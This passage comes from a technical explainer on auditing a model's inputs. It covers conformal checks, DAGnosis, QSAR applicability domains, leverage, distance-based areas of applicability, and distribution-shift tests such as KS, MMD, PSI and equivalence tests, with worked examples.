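In either case, the conformal guarantee applies only to records that are exchangeable with the calibration records. It limits how often the check flags an ordinary value, and gives no minimum for how often it catches a strange one. (Auditors can also use conformal scores to test a stream of records for change over time.)

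### Artificial records in place of the training sample

The copula could help an auditor who isn't allowed to see the training data. Seedat and colleagues explain in their software notes that the method no longer needs the real records after the initial stages. A hospital could fit the copula itself and send the auditor only artificial patient records. The tool in climb already fits and calibrates its intervals on 1,000 artificial records.

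The exact guarantee no longer holds after this change. Calibration records from a copula follow the copula's distribution, which only estimates the real one, so they are not exchangeable with real patients. If all the calibration records are artificial, coverage can fall below 95% by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions. With a distance of 0.10, coverage could be as low as 85%. Mixing in real records reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The researchers also compress the data before setting the calibration records aside, so those records influence how they are compressed, although the effect is probably small.

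The good coverage in the experiments may not carry over to real tables, which are often harder to model. The artificial data came from a multivariate normal distribution, which a Gaussian copula, the kind used by the tool in climb, can describe very well. But this copula records little more than how strongly the columns are correlated. For example, the sines and cosines of evenly spread wind directions are uncorrelated, so the copula would generate some records with both values close to 1, which is impossible for any real direction.

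The hospital can test the intervals before it sends anything. If it computes them for 1,000 real patients whose data was not used to fit the copula, about 950 values in each column should fall inside their intervals. A much lower count means the auditor will get too many false alarms, and a much higher one means the intervals are too wide to catch many problems.

Real calibration records can also cause trouble if some contain errors. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, find that outlier detection with such records tends to raise fewer false alarms than the auditor allowed for, but also to catch fewer real outliers. If typing mistakes gave two of the ten patients in the weight example prediction errors of 60 kg, the ninth-smallest error would be 60 kg, and a patient with a predicted weight of 70 kg could weigh anything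 from 10 to 130 kg without raising an alarm.

### DAGnosis, a successor that locates the problem

*DAGnosis* (Huynh, Berrevoets and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include all three of Data-SUITE's, is the most direct follow-up. It learns a graph of which columns depend directly on which others, instead of compressing the records. It then predicts each value only from the columns that carry information about it, never from the value itself.

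DAGnosis flags a record if even one value is outside its interval, so the weight of 700 kg would be enough. To limit false alarms, it divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of columns. With 20 columns and an overall rate of 10%, each value gets a 99.5% interval. Intervals with such high coverage need a lot of data. With 100 columns and an overall rate of 5%, the auditor needs at least 1,999 calibration records for the intervals to be finite.

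Huynh and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated tables after changing how some columns depend on others. They used the same false-alarm setting for both.

| Simulated table | Altered records caught, Data-SUITE | Altered records caught, DAGnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 columns, 10 links between them | 67% | 95% |
| 20 columns, 40 links | 73% | 82% |
| 100 columns, 50 links | 40% | 72% |

These tables suit DAGnosis because the researchers generated them from the kind of graph it tries to learn. The researchers also tested a version of DAGnosis that predicts each value from all the other columns. On the table with 10 links, this version caught 72%, only slightly more than Data-SUITE. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from ignoring irrelevant columns, not from keeping a value out of its own prediction.

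DAGnosis is much better than Data-SUITE at showing which column has the problem. When the researchers altered one column out of four, Data-SUITE flagged an average of 3.48 columns in the records it found inconsistent, and DAGnosis flagged 1.05. Data-SUITE flagged the extra columns for the same reason as in the blood pressure example, where one wrong reading made both look wrong.

In a test on the Adult data that divided women by income in a similar way, DAGnosis flagged the country recorded for a machine operator from Peru. All the female machine operators in the training sample were from the United States. Data-SUITE did not flag her record, and the income model misclassified it. Neither her job nor her country was unusual enough alone to explain the flag, so an auditor would need to know which columns to read together.

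Huynh and colleagues also compared DAGnosis with three outlier detectors on these data, letting each method remove the same number of records. The income model was right for 70.1% of the records kept by DAGnosis and 68.9% of those kept by isolation forest, a standard detector that looks for records a few random splits can separate from the rest. For an auditor who only wants to withhold doubtful predictions, the simpler tool did nearly as well.

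## Measuring distance from the training sample

An auditor can measure how far a whole record is from the training sample instead of testing each value separately. Chemists have done this for regulators for about two decades. They use quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models, which predict a property of a substance, such as its toxicity to fish, from numbers called descriptors that describe its molecular structure. A QSAR model's applicability domain is the range of chemicals for which it can make reliable predictions.

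### What chemical regulators ask for

Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) explain in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* that REACH, a European law, lets companies use QSAR predictions when they lack experimental data, provided they can justify the model. Under the 2004 principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a valid model needs a clearly defined property, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of how well it fits and predicts, and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism.

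The OECD's 2007 guidance illustrates the domain with alcohols. Suppose developers know the narcotic effects of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, and fit a line that predicts the effect from molecular weight. Pentanol is inside the domain because it belongs to the same family and its weight is between those of two training chemicals. Methanol is lighter than all the training chemicals and octanol is heavier, so both are outside.

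A chemical can be within the numerical range of the training data and still act differently from the training chemicals. Esters, for example, usually have a narcotic effect on aquatic animals. But a halogen atom in one position makes an ester react with large molecules in the body, which makes it much more toxic. If the training data doesn't include this arrangement of atoms, a model may treat the chemical as an ordinary ester.

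Under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), regulators should assess each prediction as well as the model. They check that the input is correct, that the substance is within the model's domain, that the prediction is reliable, and that it suits the regulatory purpose. If the substance is clearly outside the domain, they should disregard the prediction unless there is a valid reason to use it, such as the experiment being technically impossible. For borderline cases, they can look at how well the model predicts the results for similar substances that laboratories have already tested.

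The framework doesn't prescribe a method or a threshold, partly because scientists haven't agreed on one. The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2024) adds a reporting format for results that combine several predictions. Developers often omit the domain. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found no explicit domain for 32 (about 37%) of the thyroid disruption models it covers.

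### Ranges and hulls

The simplest domain is a box that runs from the lowest to the highest training value of each descriptor. Like a schema's range checks, the box ignores correlations between descriptors. Principal component analysis can reduce this problem by rotating the box to follow the data.

A convex hull fits the training records more tightly. It is the smallest convex region that contains them all, and in two dimensions it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around them.

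Neither method detects gaps in the middle of the training data. In the earlier example, the broken wind sensor's reading falls at the empty centre of a circle of genuine records. That point is inside the box, the hull, and the narrow bands that conformance constraints use instead of a hull.

### Leverage

Leverage measures how far a record is from the average of the training sample, taking account of how the descriptors vary together. The formula is

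h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

where X is a table with one row per training record and x is the new record. Each row starts with a 1, followed by the descriptors. With a single descriptor, the formula becomes

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x_i − x̄)²

where n is the number of training records and x̄ is their average. The usual warning level is 3p/n, where p is the number of descriptors plus one. Because the leverages of the training records always add up to p, this is three times their average.

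For the five training alcohols, the number of carbon atoms can stand in for molecular weight, since each extra carbon adds the same weight. The average is 4.4 carbon atoms, and the squared differences from it add up to 17.2.

| Alcohol | Carbon atoms | In training | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methanol | 1 | No | 0.87 |
| Ethanol | 2 | Yes | 0.53 |
| Propanol | 3 | Yes | 0.31 |
| Butanol | 4 | Yes | 0.21 |
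| Pentanol | 5 | No | 0.22 |
| Hexanol | 6 | Yes | 0.35 |
| Heptanol | 7 | Yes | 0.59 |
| Octanol | 8 | No | 0.95 |
| Nonanol | 9 | No | 1.43 |

The warning level is 3 × 2 / 5 = 1.2. Methanol and octanol pass, although the range check rejects both, and nonanol is the first longer alcohol to fail. The level is this high because the sample is so small. A training record's leverage can never exceed 1, so a warning level above 1 is a sign of too few records. A model with 20 descriptors needs more than 63 records to bring the level below 1.

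The warning level doesn't correspond to a fixed false-alarm rate, either. In an example from the OECD guidance, a fish-toxicity model with one descriptor and 86 training chemicals has a warning level of 0.07. Six of the training chemicals (7%) and two of the eight test chemicals exceed it. If the descriptor were normally distributed, only about 2.5% of ordinary chemicals would exceed it.

Some papers, such as *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption*, count only the descriptors in p and write the level as 3(p + 1)/n. The result is the same, but mixing the two conventions gives the wrong level. If the auditor forgets the column of ones, leverage measures distance from zero instead of from the average, and methanol would have the lowest leverage in the table.

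In a linear regression, leverage is directly related to error. If the noise variance is the same everywhere, the variance of the fitted value at x is the noise variance times h. Other kinds of model have no such simple relation. Leverage also misses gaps in the training data. The broken wind sensor's reading is exactly at the average, so it gets the lowest possible leverage.

### Distance to the nearest training records

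An auditor can detect inputs that fall in gaps in the training data by measuring each input's distance to the nearest training record. Genuine wind directions have close neighbours on the circle, while the centre is a full radius away from every training record. The auditor can also average the distances to several neighbours, so that a single odd training record doesn't make a new record near it look normal.

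For molecules, a common measure of closeness is the Tanimoto coefficient, which compares the structural fragments in two molecules and ranges from 0 to 1. The OECD guidance warns that two chemicals may score 0.8 with one list of fragments and look dissimilar with another.

Some tools combine several measures, and the rule for combining them can greatly change how many chemicals are accepted. *GenoITS*, a system for predicting damage to genes, runs four domain checks and accepts a chemical that passes any one. The OECD guidance describes a four-stage procedure in which a chemical has to pass every stage. If each check independently passed 80% of chemicals, the first rule would accept 99.8% of them and the second would accept 41%.

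Sahigara and colleagues judge a domain measure by comparing the model's error on test chemicals inside and outside the domain. If the error is lower outside, the domain was poorly drawn. *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* also considers the share of chemicals that remain inside, since a model can easily look accurate on a very small domain.

Sahigara and colleagues found no strict rules in the literature for setting a distance threshold. Ecologists have since proposed basing the threshold on how developers test the model.

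### The area of applicability

Ecologists often measure something, such as the number of plant species, at a few places and train a model to predict it everywhere else from climate and other data. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space*, propose a way to find the part of the map where the model's measured accuracy should still hold. They call it the area of applicability.

The method first scales each input by subtracting its training average and dividing by its standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a weight for how important that input is to the model. The dissimilarity index of a new place k is

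DI_k = d_k / d̄

where d_k is the distance to the nearest training record and d̄ is the average distance between training records. In one of the paper's illustrations, the nearest record is 114.05 units away and the average distance is 124.1, so the index is 0.92.

The threshold comes from cross-validation, in which developers split the training data into groups, called folds, and predict each fold with a model trained on the others. Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index of every training record using its nearest neighbour in a different fold. They set the threshold at the highest of these values, excluding outliers more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile, because developers have measured the model's error at these distances and have no evidence about its error at greater distances.

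The folds must suit the task. Meyer and Pebesma simulated 500 training records in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, nearly every record had a close neighbour in another fold, so the estimated error was low (0.019) and the area of applicability was small. When they kept each cluster in one fold, the estimate rose to 0.036 and the area became much larger. The true error was 0.022 inside the smaller area and 0.046 inside the larger one, so each estimate was roughly right for its area.

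#### Weights that depend on the model

Meyer and Pebesma measure an input's importance by shuffling its values and seeing how much the model's error increases. In their main example, the resulting weights ranged from 1.5 to 12, so a difference of one standard deviation in the most important input counted eight times as much as the same difference in the least important one.

This makes the check partly dependent on the model, so two models fitted on the same sample can have different areas of applicability. An auditor needs access to the model to calculate its weights, though experts could also choose weights by hand. In this example, the weights raised the correlation between the index and the model's true error from 0.62 to 0.71. But they also hide large changes in inputs that the model hardly uses, which makes sense for predicting errors but less so for an auditor who wants to know whether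 the population has changed.

#### Does the area predict errors?

Meyer and Pebesma simulated a quantity across Europe from real climate data so that they would know the true error everywhere. They repeated this 972 times with different quantities and samples of 25 to 100 training places. On average, the model's error inside the area matched the cross-validation estimate, while the error outside was considerably higher. Their main example used 50 training places and had an estimated error of 0.08.

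| Part of the map | Error (root mean square) | Correlation with true values |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the area | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Outside the area | 0.44 | Below 0 |
| Whole map | 0.10 | 0.93 |

The error outside was six times as high, but these figures imply that only about 3% of the map was outside. The model was a random forest, whose uncertainty is often measured by how much its decision trees' predictions differ. Here, those differences did not show where the errors were.

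The index was much less useful for ranking places inside the area. An error estimate based on it explained an average of 21% of the variation in the true error across the simulations. The simulations also favoured the method because climate almost completely determined the simulated quantity, so most errors came from gaps in the training data. In real tasks, missing inputs and noise matter more. Meyer and Pebesma regard being inside the area as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable prediction.

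### Counting the neighbours

A single isolated training record can make every place near it seem similar to the training data. In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) therefore count how many training records lie within the threshold distance of a new place. A count of zero means the place is outside the area of applicability.

They tested this on a simulated map of Europe with 100 training places, either spread at random or grouped in ten clusters. For each measure, they fitted a curve to the cross-validation results and used it to predict the typical error at each level of the measure. The table shows how well these predictions agreed with the true errors inside the area, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

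| Training places | Distance to nearest record (R²) | Number of neighbours (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Clustered | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The count did better in both cases, especially with clustered data. Cross-validation underestimated the errors at places inside the area with few neighbours and overestimated them at places with many. But these figures describe average errors for groups of places, not individual predictions, and they come from one simulated quantity. In some parts of the clustered map, the count greatly overestimated the error.

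Schumacher and colleagues also mapped plant species in South America from 703 real samples. In the western Amazon, the nearest training record was usually similar, but few others were. This example can't show which measure is better, because the true number of species is unknown for most of the continent, but researchers can use it to decide where to collect more samples.

### Why hulls and distances fail in many dimensions

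With enough columns, almost every new record is outside the training hull, even if the distribution hasn't changed. Suppose a training sample has 1,999 records. In each column, a new value from the same distribution is equally likely to have any rank among the 2,000, so it has a 0.1% chance of being the highest or lowest. With 1,000 independent columns, the chance that at least one value is outside its training range is 63%. The hull lies inside the box formed by those ranges, so even more records fall outside the hull.

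If there are at least as many columns as training records, the convex hull of the training data is useless. Three records in three dimensions form a flat triangle, and a fourth will almost never lie exactly on it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) makes this point more generally.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that the problem affects any realistic dataset with more than about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem about N points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point is inside their hull approaches 1 if N is above

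2^(d/2) / d

and 0 if N is below it. For 100 dimensions, the formula gives about 11 trillion points. The reason is that most of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface, an effect that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also uses to explain why models must extrapolate. The outer 5% of the radius contains 14% of the volume in three dimensions and 99.4% in 100.

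Image classifiers often do well on test images even though nearly all of those images are outside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull doesn't indicate poor performance. The distance from the hull may still matter. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) finds that CIFAR-10 test images are outside the hull but not very far from it.

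A single faulty value also becomes harder to detect from distances as the number of columns grows. Suppose the data has d independent columns, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two ordinary records then averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). A faulty value that is five standard deviations too high adds about 25. With two columns, ordinary squared distances are around 4, give or take 4, so the fault is obvious. With 1,000 columns, they are around 2,000, give or take 89, so an increase of 25 is well within the ordinary variation.

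#### Distances in a learned representation

One reply is to measure distance in a neural network's learned representation instead of between the raw inputs. Meyer and Pebesma mention a 2019 proposal of this kind by Janet and colleagues and note that it works only for neural networks.

Using a learned representation doesn't make the training data's convex hull a useful test. Balestriero and colleagues took a network that turns each image into 512 numbers and picked 10, 20 or 30 of them at random. The table shows the share of test images inside the training hull.

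| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so a convex hull check on 30 numbers would have wrongly flagged at least 86% of them. Reducing the data to two dimensions for a plot can hide the problem. When Balestriero and colleagues plotted the corners of an eight-dimensional cube this way, many corners appeared to be surrounded by others, although every corner is outside the hull of the rest.

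These results are about hulls, so they don't rule out using distances. An auditor can set a distance threshold from held-out records, which limits false alarms in any number of dimensions. High dimensionality reduces the check's power to detect unusual inputs, and a good representation can restore some of that power by leaving out irrelevant detail. However, the network that produces the representation may also leave out the detail that changed. If it gives a strange input nearly the same numbers as an ordinary training record, the input will pass the check, and a model that relies on those numbers will handle it like the ordinary record.

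## Comparing a whole batch: tests for distribution shift

Distance checks can miss a change in the population. If a clinic's patients are ten years older on average than the training patients, each may still have close neighbours in the training sample. The auditor therefore also needs to compare whole batches.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues set out a procedure with three steps:

1. Turn each record into a shorter list of numbers.
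2. Run one or more two-sample tests on those numbers.
3. Combine the results into one verdict for the batch.

They compared several options for the first two steps. The main tests were the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, maximum mean discrepancy and a classifier.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one column at a time. For every value z, the auditor works out what share of each sample is at or below z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

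Z = max |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

where F_p(z) is the share in the reference sample and F_q(z) is the share in the new batch. Suppose 60% of the reference patients and 45% of the new ones are 50 or younger, and the gap is smaller at every other age. Then Z is 0.15. With n reference records and m new ones, the 5% threshold is about

1.36 × √((n + m) / nm)

For 100 records a side this is 0.19, so a gap of 0.15 does not raise an alarm.

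Most records have more than one column. An auditor who tests 32 independent columns at the 5% level has an 81% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 32 columns, the auditor raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 5%/32, or 0.16%.

The correction works however the columns are related, but it makes real changes harder to detect. With 100 records on each side, the gap needed for an alarm rises from 0.19 to 0.27. If the auditor tested each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, the gap would have to reach 0.32. This is one reason to reduce each record to fewer columns before testing.

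Testing columns separately also misses changes in how they vary together. Suppose half the patients in both samples have high blood pressure and half are overweight. In the reference sample the same patients have both conditions, but in the new batch no patient has both. Each column has the same distribution as before, so no test on single columns can detect the change, however many patients there are. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, cite experiments in which column-by-column KS tests did little better than chance on changes of this kind.

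### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the columns at once. It needs a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two records are. Rabanser and colleagues used

k(x, y) = e^(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the records and σ is the median distance between records when both samples are pooled. The score is 1 for identical records and approaches 0 as they get further apart. The squared MMD is then

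(average k within the reference sample) + (average k within the new batch) − 2 × (average k between the two)

leaving out each record's comparison with itself. If both samples come from the same distribution, records are about as similar across the samples as within them, and the result is close to zero.

For example, suppose the reference sample contains the values 1 and 2, and the new batch contains 4 and 5. The median distance is 2.5. The average similarity is 0.67 within each sample and 0.065 between them, so the squared MMD is 0.67 + 0.67 − 2 × 0.065 = 1.21.

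To judge whether 1.21 is large, the auditor shuffles the records and recalculates, as described earlier. Four records can form two pairs in only three ways, and the other two ways give −0.72 and −0.49. Since 1.21 is the largest of the three values, the p-value is 1/3. That is the smallest p-value possible with two records a side, so the test can never be significant at the 5% level, however far apart the samples are. It needs at least four records a side, which allow 35 splits.

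Given enough records, MMD with this kernel can detect any difference between two distributions, including the one in the blood pressure example. But it compares every record with every other, so ten times as many records take about a hundred times as long. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues ran it on no more than 1,000 new images. Pullu and colleagues used an approximation called random Fourier features, which turns each record into a few hundred numbers and compares their averages. The approximation's running time grows only in proportion to the number of records.

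### A classifier as a test

The third test is the domain classifier described earlier. Its p-value comes from the number of held-out records it assigns to the correct sample. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) gets the p-value by shuffling the labels instead.

The classifier's accuracy also gives a minimum size for the shift. If the two samples are equally large, the total variation distance between their distributions is at least

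2 × accuracy − 1

A classifier that is right 60% of the time on a large held-out set therefore implies a distance of at least about 0.2. The true distance may be larger, because a better classifier might exist.

Unlike the other two tests, the classifier can also show the auditor what has changed. In all their experiments, Rabanser and colleagues found that the images the classifier most confidently assigned to the new batch were useful for describing the shift.

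### What *Failing Loudly* found

The researchers drew between 10 and 10,000 images from versions of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets altered by ten kinds of shift. Some shifts added random noise at one of three strengths, or rotated, moved and zoomed the images. Others removed images of one class, or made adversarial changes, small changes designed to make a model misclassify an image. Two combined a change to the images with a change in the mix of classes. Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned, and the researchers repeated the experiments on five random splits of the data.

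They also tried several ways to shorten the records, including principal component analysis, an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it), and an ordinary image classifier. They tried the autoencoder both with and without training. With the classifier, its ten output probabilities, one per class, replaced the image. The table shows how often some of the combinations detected a shift, averaged over all the shifts.

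| Test and input | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS, raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS, principal components | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| KS, untrained autoencoder | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| KS, classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD, raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| MMD, untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
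| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on the classifier's probabilities did best overall. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the heavy correction. The choice of shifts may partly explain this. Noise and rotation change the distribution of individual pixels, which KS tests can detect. None of the ten shifts was designed to change only how pixels vary together.

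Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the shift. When the new batch contained only zeros, some of them rotated or moved, the best method detected the shift every time with just 20 images. It detected the weakest noise in only 10% of runs, even with 10,000 images. With 100 images, the best method detected 64% of the shifts that affected every image and 25% of those that affected one image in ten. So when one of these tests detects no shift, the auditor should report which shifts the test could have detected.

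### Later benchmarks

*Failing Loudly* dates from 2018, and later work has confirmed its figures and found problems that did not arise with small images. Pullu and colleagues repeated three of its tests, though not the winning method, and got detection rates that differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. In their version, adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 were the hardest to detect. With 1,000 images, the KS tests found none of them and MMD found 7%.

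They then divided a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, into 50 windows. They added an artificial shift to some windows and compared each window with a reference table. The column-by-column KS test flagged every window, including those without an added shift.

The cause was two columns of identifiers, one with about 5.9 million distinct values. The researchers had compared the first 10,000 rows of the reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each window, and these contained different identifiers. The gap in those columns was about 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the shift they wanted to find and a threshold of about 0.02 at these sample sizes. Auditors can guard against this by leaving out identifiers or sampling both tables the same way.

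MMD did much better on the same table. With a threshold based on windows that had no added shift, it flagged 80.4% of the windows with a strong shift and 3.2% of those with none. It flagged none of the windows with a weak shift, which changed less than 0.6% of the labels. But the researchers changed only an artificial label, which they included in the test, and left every input as it was. A test on the inputs alone would have had no shift to detect, so these results are not evidence about input audits.

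*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares methods from two software libraries on aerial photographs. Larger batches generally raised the detection rate, but by very different amounts. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps at all values instead of taking the largest, did well even with the smallest batches. DataEval's documentation also recommends it for subtle changes spread across a distribution, and suggests the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the tails, for rare, extreme values. An auditor should choose a test before seeing the data, since running all the tests and reporting the smallest p-value raises the false-alarm rate.

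Auditors often have a large reference sample but very few new records, a case that *LOTTERY* (2026) addresses. A larger reference sample helps only up to a point. With 100 new records and 100 reference records, the KS threshold is 0.19, and adding more reference records can't lower it below 0.14.

### The population stability index

Banks have their own test for shift that is older than most machine learning systems. A lender that approves 100 customers with a predicted default rate of 5% has to wait a year to see whether about five of them default. Lenders therefore check in the meantime whether their customers still resemble those used to build the model, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*.

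The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts customers into bins, for instance by income, and calculates

PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) ln(p_j / q_j)

where q_j is the share of reference customers in bin j and p_j is the share of current ones. The index is zero if all the shares match.

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may mean rebuilding the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these cut-offs to a 1994 book on credit scoring, which did not derive them from any error rate. A high PSI at an American bank may still lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve, according to *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018).

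The blood-test example shows how the rule can mislead. Half the training patients had a high result. Under the label shift, 60% did, and the PSI is

0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5) − 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.04

Under the covariate shift, 80% had a high result, and the PSI was 0.42. Someone following the rule would therefore do nothing about the label shift, which made the model's estimates much too low, but would consider rebuilding the model after the covariate shift, when its estimates were exactly right.

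A high PSI can also come from a change in measurement. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a model treats people with more than two recent credit enquiries as high-risk. A new lender then checks everyone's credit for marketing, which adds an enquiry to each person's record. Many people now look riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. Someone has to investigate, because a real change in customers could raise the PSI in the same way.

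#### Why the cut-offs depend on sample size

Random variation makes the index positive even without a shift. With n records a side and B bins, its expected value is about

2(B − 1) / n

With 10 bins and 200 records a side, the expected value is 2 × 9 / 200 = 0.09, just below the first cut-off of 0.1. About 35% of batches of this size would exceed that cut-off by chance. With 10,000 records a side, the expected value falls to 0.0018.

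Small lenders are therefore likely to get false alarms. Potgieter and colleagues simulated portfolios with 10 equal bins and no shift, treating the reference shares as exact. The PSI exceeded 0.25 in 24% of portfolios with 50 borrowers and in 0.9% of those with 100.

In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of checks on income data that did not change, using 10 bins and a cut-off of 0.2, and found a similar pattern.

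| Records per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |

These are averages over five runs on one dataset, so the numbers will differ on other datasets. Checking every day also produces more false alarms, as the next section explains.

Potgieter and colleagues also criticise the index for missing real shifts in large samples. When they simulated a shift with a true PSI of 0.1, only 0.03% of portfolios with 500 borrowers exceeded 0.25. But the rule is meant to work this way, since 0.1 is well below the 0.25 cut-off for rebuilding. The rule of thumb does not show whether a shift of that size matters to the lender.

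### The problem with very large samples

Statistical tests such as KS take sample size into account, which creates the opposite problem.

| Records a side | 5% threshold for the KS gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 |

With 100,000 patients in each group, the test raises an alarm if 50% of the reference patients and 50.7% of the new ones are under 60. Hardly any model would perform noticeably worse because of that difference. Two real populations are almost never identical, so a test for an exact match will raise an alarm if the auditor collects enough data.

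An auditor could test a random 100 records instead, but would miss some large differences as well as the trivial ones. It is better to measure the difference using all the data, and then judge whether it is big enough to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest reporting effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is and do not grow with the sample size.

DataEval builds a similar idea into one of its tests, which compares how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the new records and the reference records. The test averages the error over the whole batch but sets the threshold as if the batch had no more than 75 records. The average then has to rise by about 0.2 standard deviations to raise an alarm, even in a batch of a million records.

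### Tests with a stated tolerance

An auditor can also put the tolerance into the hypothesis. In *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, Liu and Gandy (2026) distinguish three kinds of test. Here, D is the difference between the two distributions, and θ is the largest difference the auditor would accept.

- A standard test assumes D = 0 and looks for evidence of any difference.
- A tolerance test, which they call robust, assumes D ≤ θ and looks for evidence that the difference is too large.
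- An equivalence test assumes D ≥ θ and looks for evidence that the difference is acceptably small.

Suppose half the reference patients had a high blood test result, and the auditor accepts a change of up to five percentage points in that share. The table shows the result each statistical test would give at the 5% significance level.

| High results | Standard test | Tolerance test | Equivalence test |
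|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | No alarm | No alarm | Similarity not shown |
| 520 of 1,000 | No alarm | No alarm | Similarity shown |
| 600 of 1,000 | Alarm | Alarm | Similarity not shown |
| 50,800 of 100,000 | Alarm | No alarm | Similarity shown |

The first row shows why the equivalence test suits someone who has to vouch for a system. A hundred patients are too few to tell whether the distribution has shifted, but the result of the first two tests is "no alarm", which a reader could easily mistake for a pass. A batch passes the equivalence test only if there is enough evidence that any shift is within the tolerance. With this tolerance, a batch of fewer than about 290 patients can never pass, even if exactly half have a high result.

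Regulators have long used equivalence tests to decide whether a cheaper drug works like an existing one. Liu and Gandy extend these tests to whole distributions by measuring D with MMD. One version relies on a normal approximation and can produce too many false findings of similarity when the tolerance is small. A second version, which resamples the data, controls this error better but needs more records to show similarity.

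Choosing the tolerance, θ, is the harder problem for an auditor, because few people could say what an MMD of 0.05 means for patients. Liu and Gandy suggest calculating the smallest tolerance at which the test would have a chosen power. The auditor then knows what the data can show, but still has to decide what difference is acceptable.

Potgieter and colleagues offer a tolerance that is easier to interpret: the largest acceptable change δ in the share of customers in any bin. If no share changes by more than δ and each bin's default rate stays the same, the portfolio's predicted default rate changes by at most δ times the sum of the bins' default rates. For five bins with default rates of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15%, a tolerance of four percentage points limits the change to 1.2 points.

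Their test uses the statistic

PRS = Σ (p_j − q_j)² / q_j

and returns green, amber or red, depending on how the result compares with δ and a multiple of it. However, the δ they recommend shrinks as the sample grows. It is 4 percentage points for 50 borrowers in 5 bins, and 0.15 points for 10,000 borrowers in 20 bins. In one of their examples with 10,000 borrowers, every bin should have held 5% of them, and none was off by more than 0.72 points. The result was still red. The recommended setting therefore brings back the large-sample problem that the tolerance was meant to solve. An auditor can avoid this by fixing δ in advance, based on what would matter to the people affected.

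### How input audits relate to shift detection

Input audits, shift detection and some output audits use the same statistics. MMD, for example, works the same way on a model's inputs and its outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used it to check whether companies that host Meta's Llama language models serve the versions Meta released. They compared text from 31 services with text from the original models and found that 11 of the services differed.

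The differences lie in who needs the result and what they will do with it.

| | Shift detection | Out-of-distribution detection | Input audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reader | Engineers who maintain the model | The system or person handling one case | Someone who must judge or answer for the system |
| Verdict on | A batch | One record | Often both |
| Use of the model | Common | Common | Best avoided, or reported separately |

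An audit file should record the test's threshold and power, because an auditor has to convince a third party who didn't see the data, such as a regulator or a court. An engineer, by contrast, can adjust a threshold after a few false alarms without needing to tell anyone else. Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring of medical AI should use hypothesis tests because explicit error rates fit what regulators require. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

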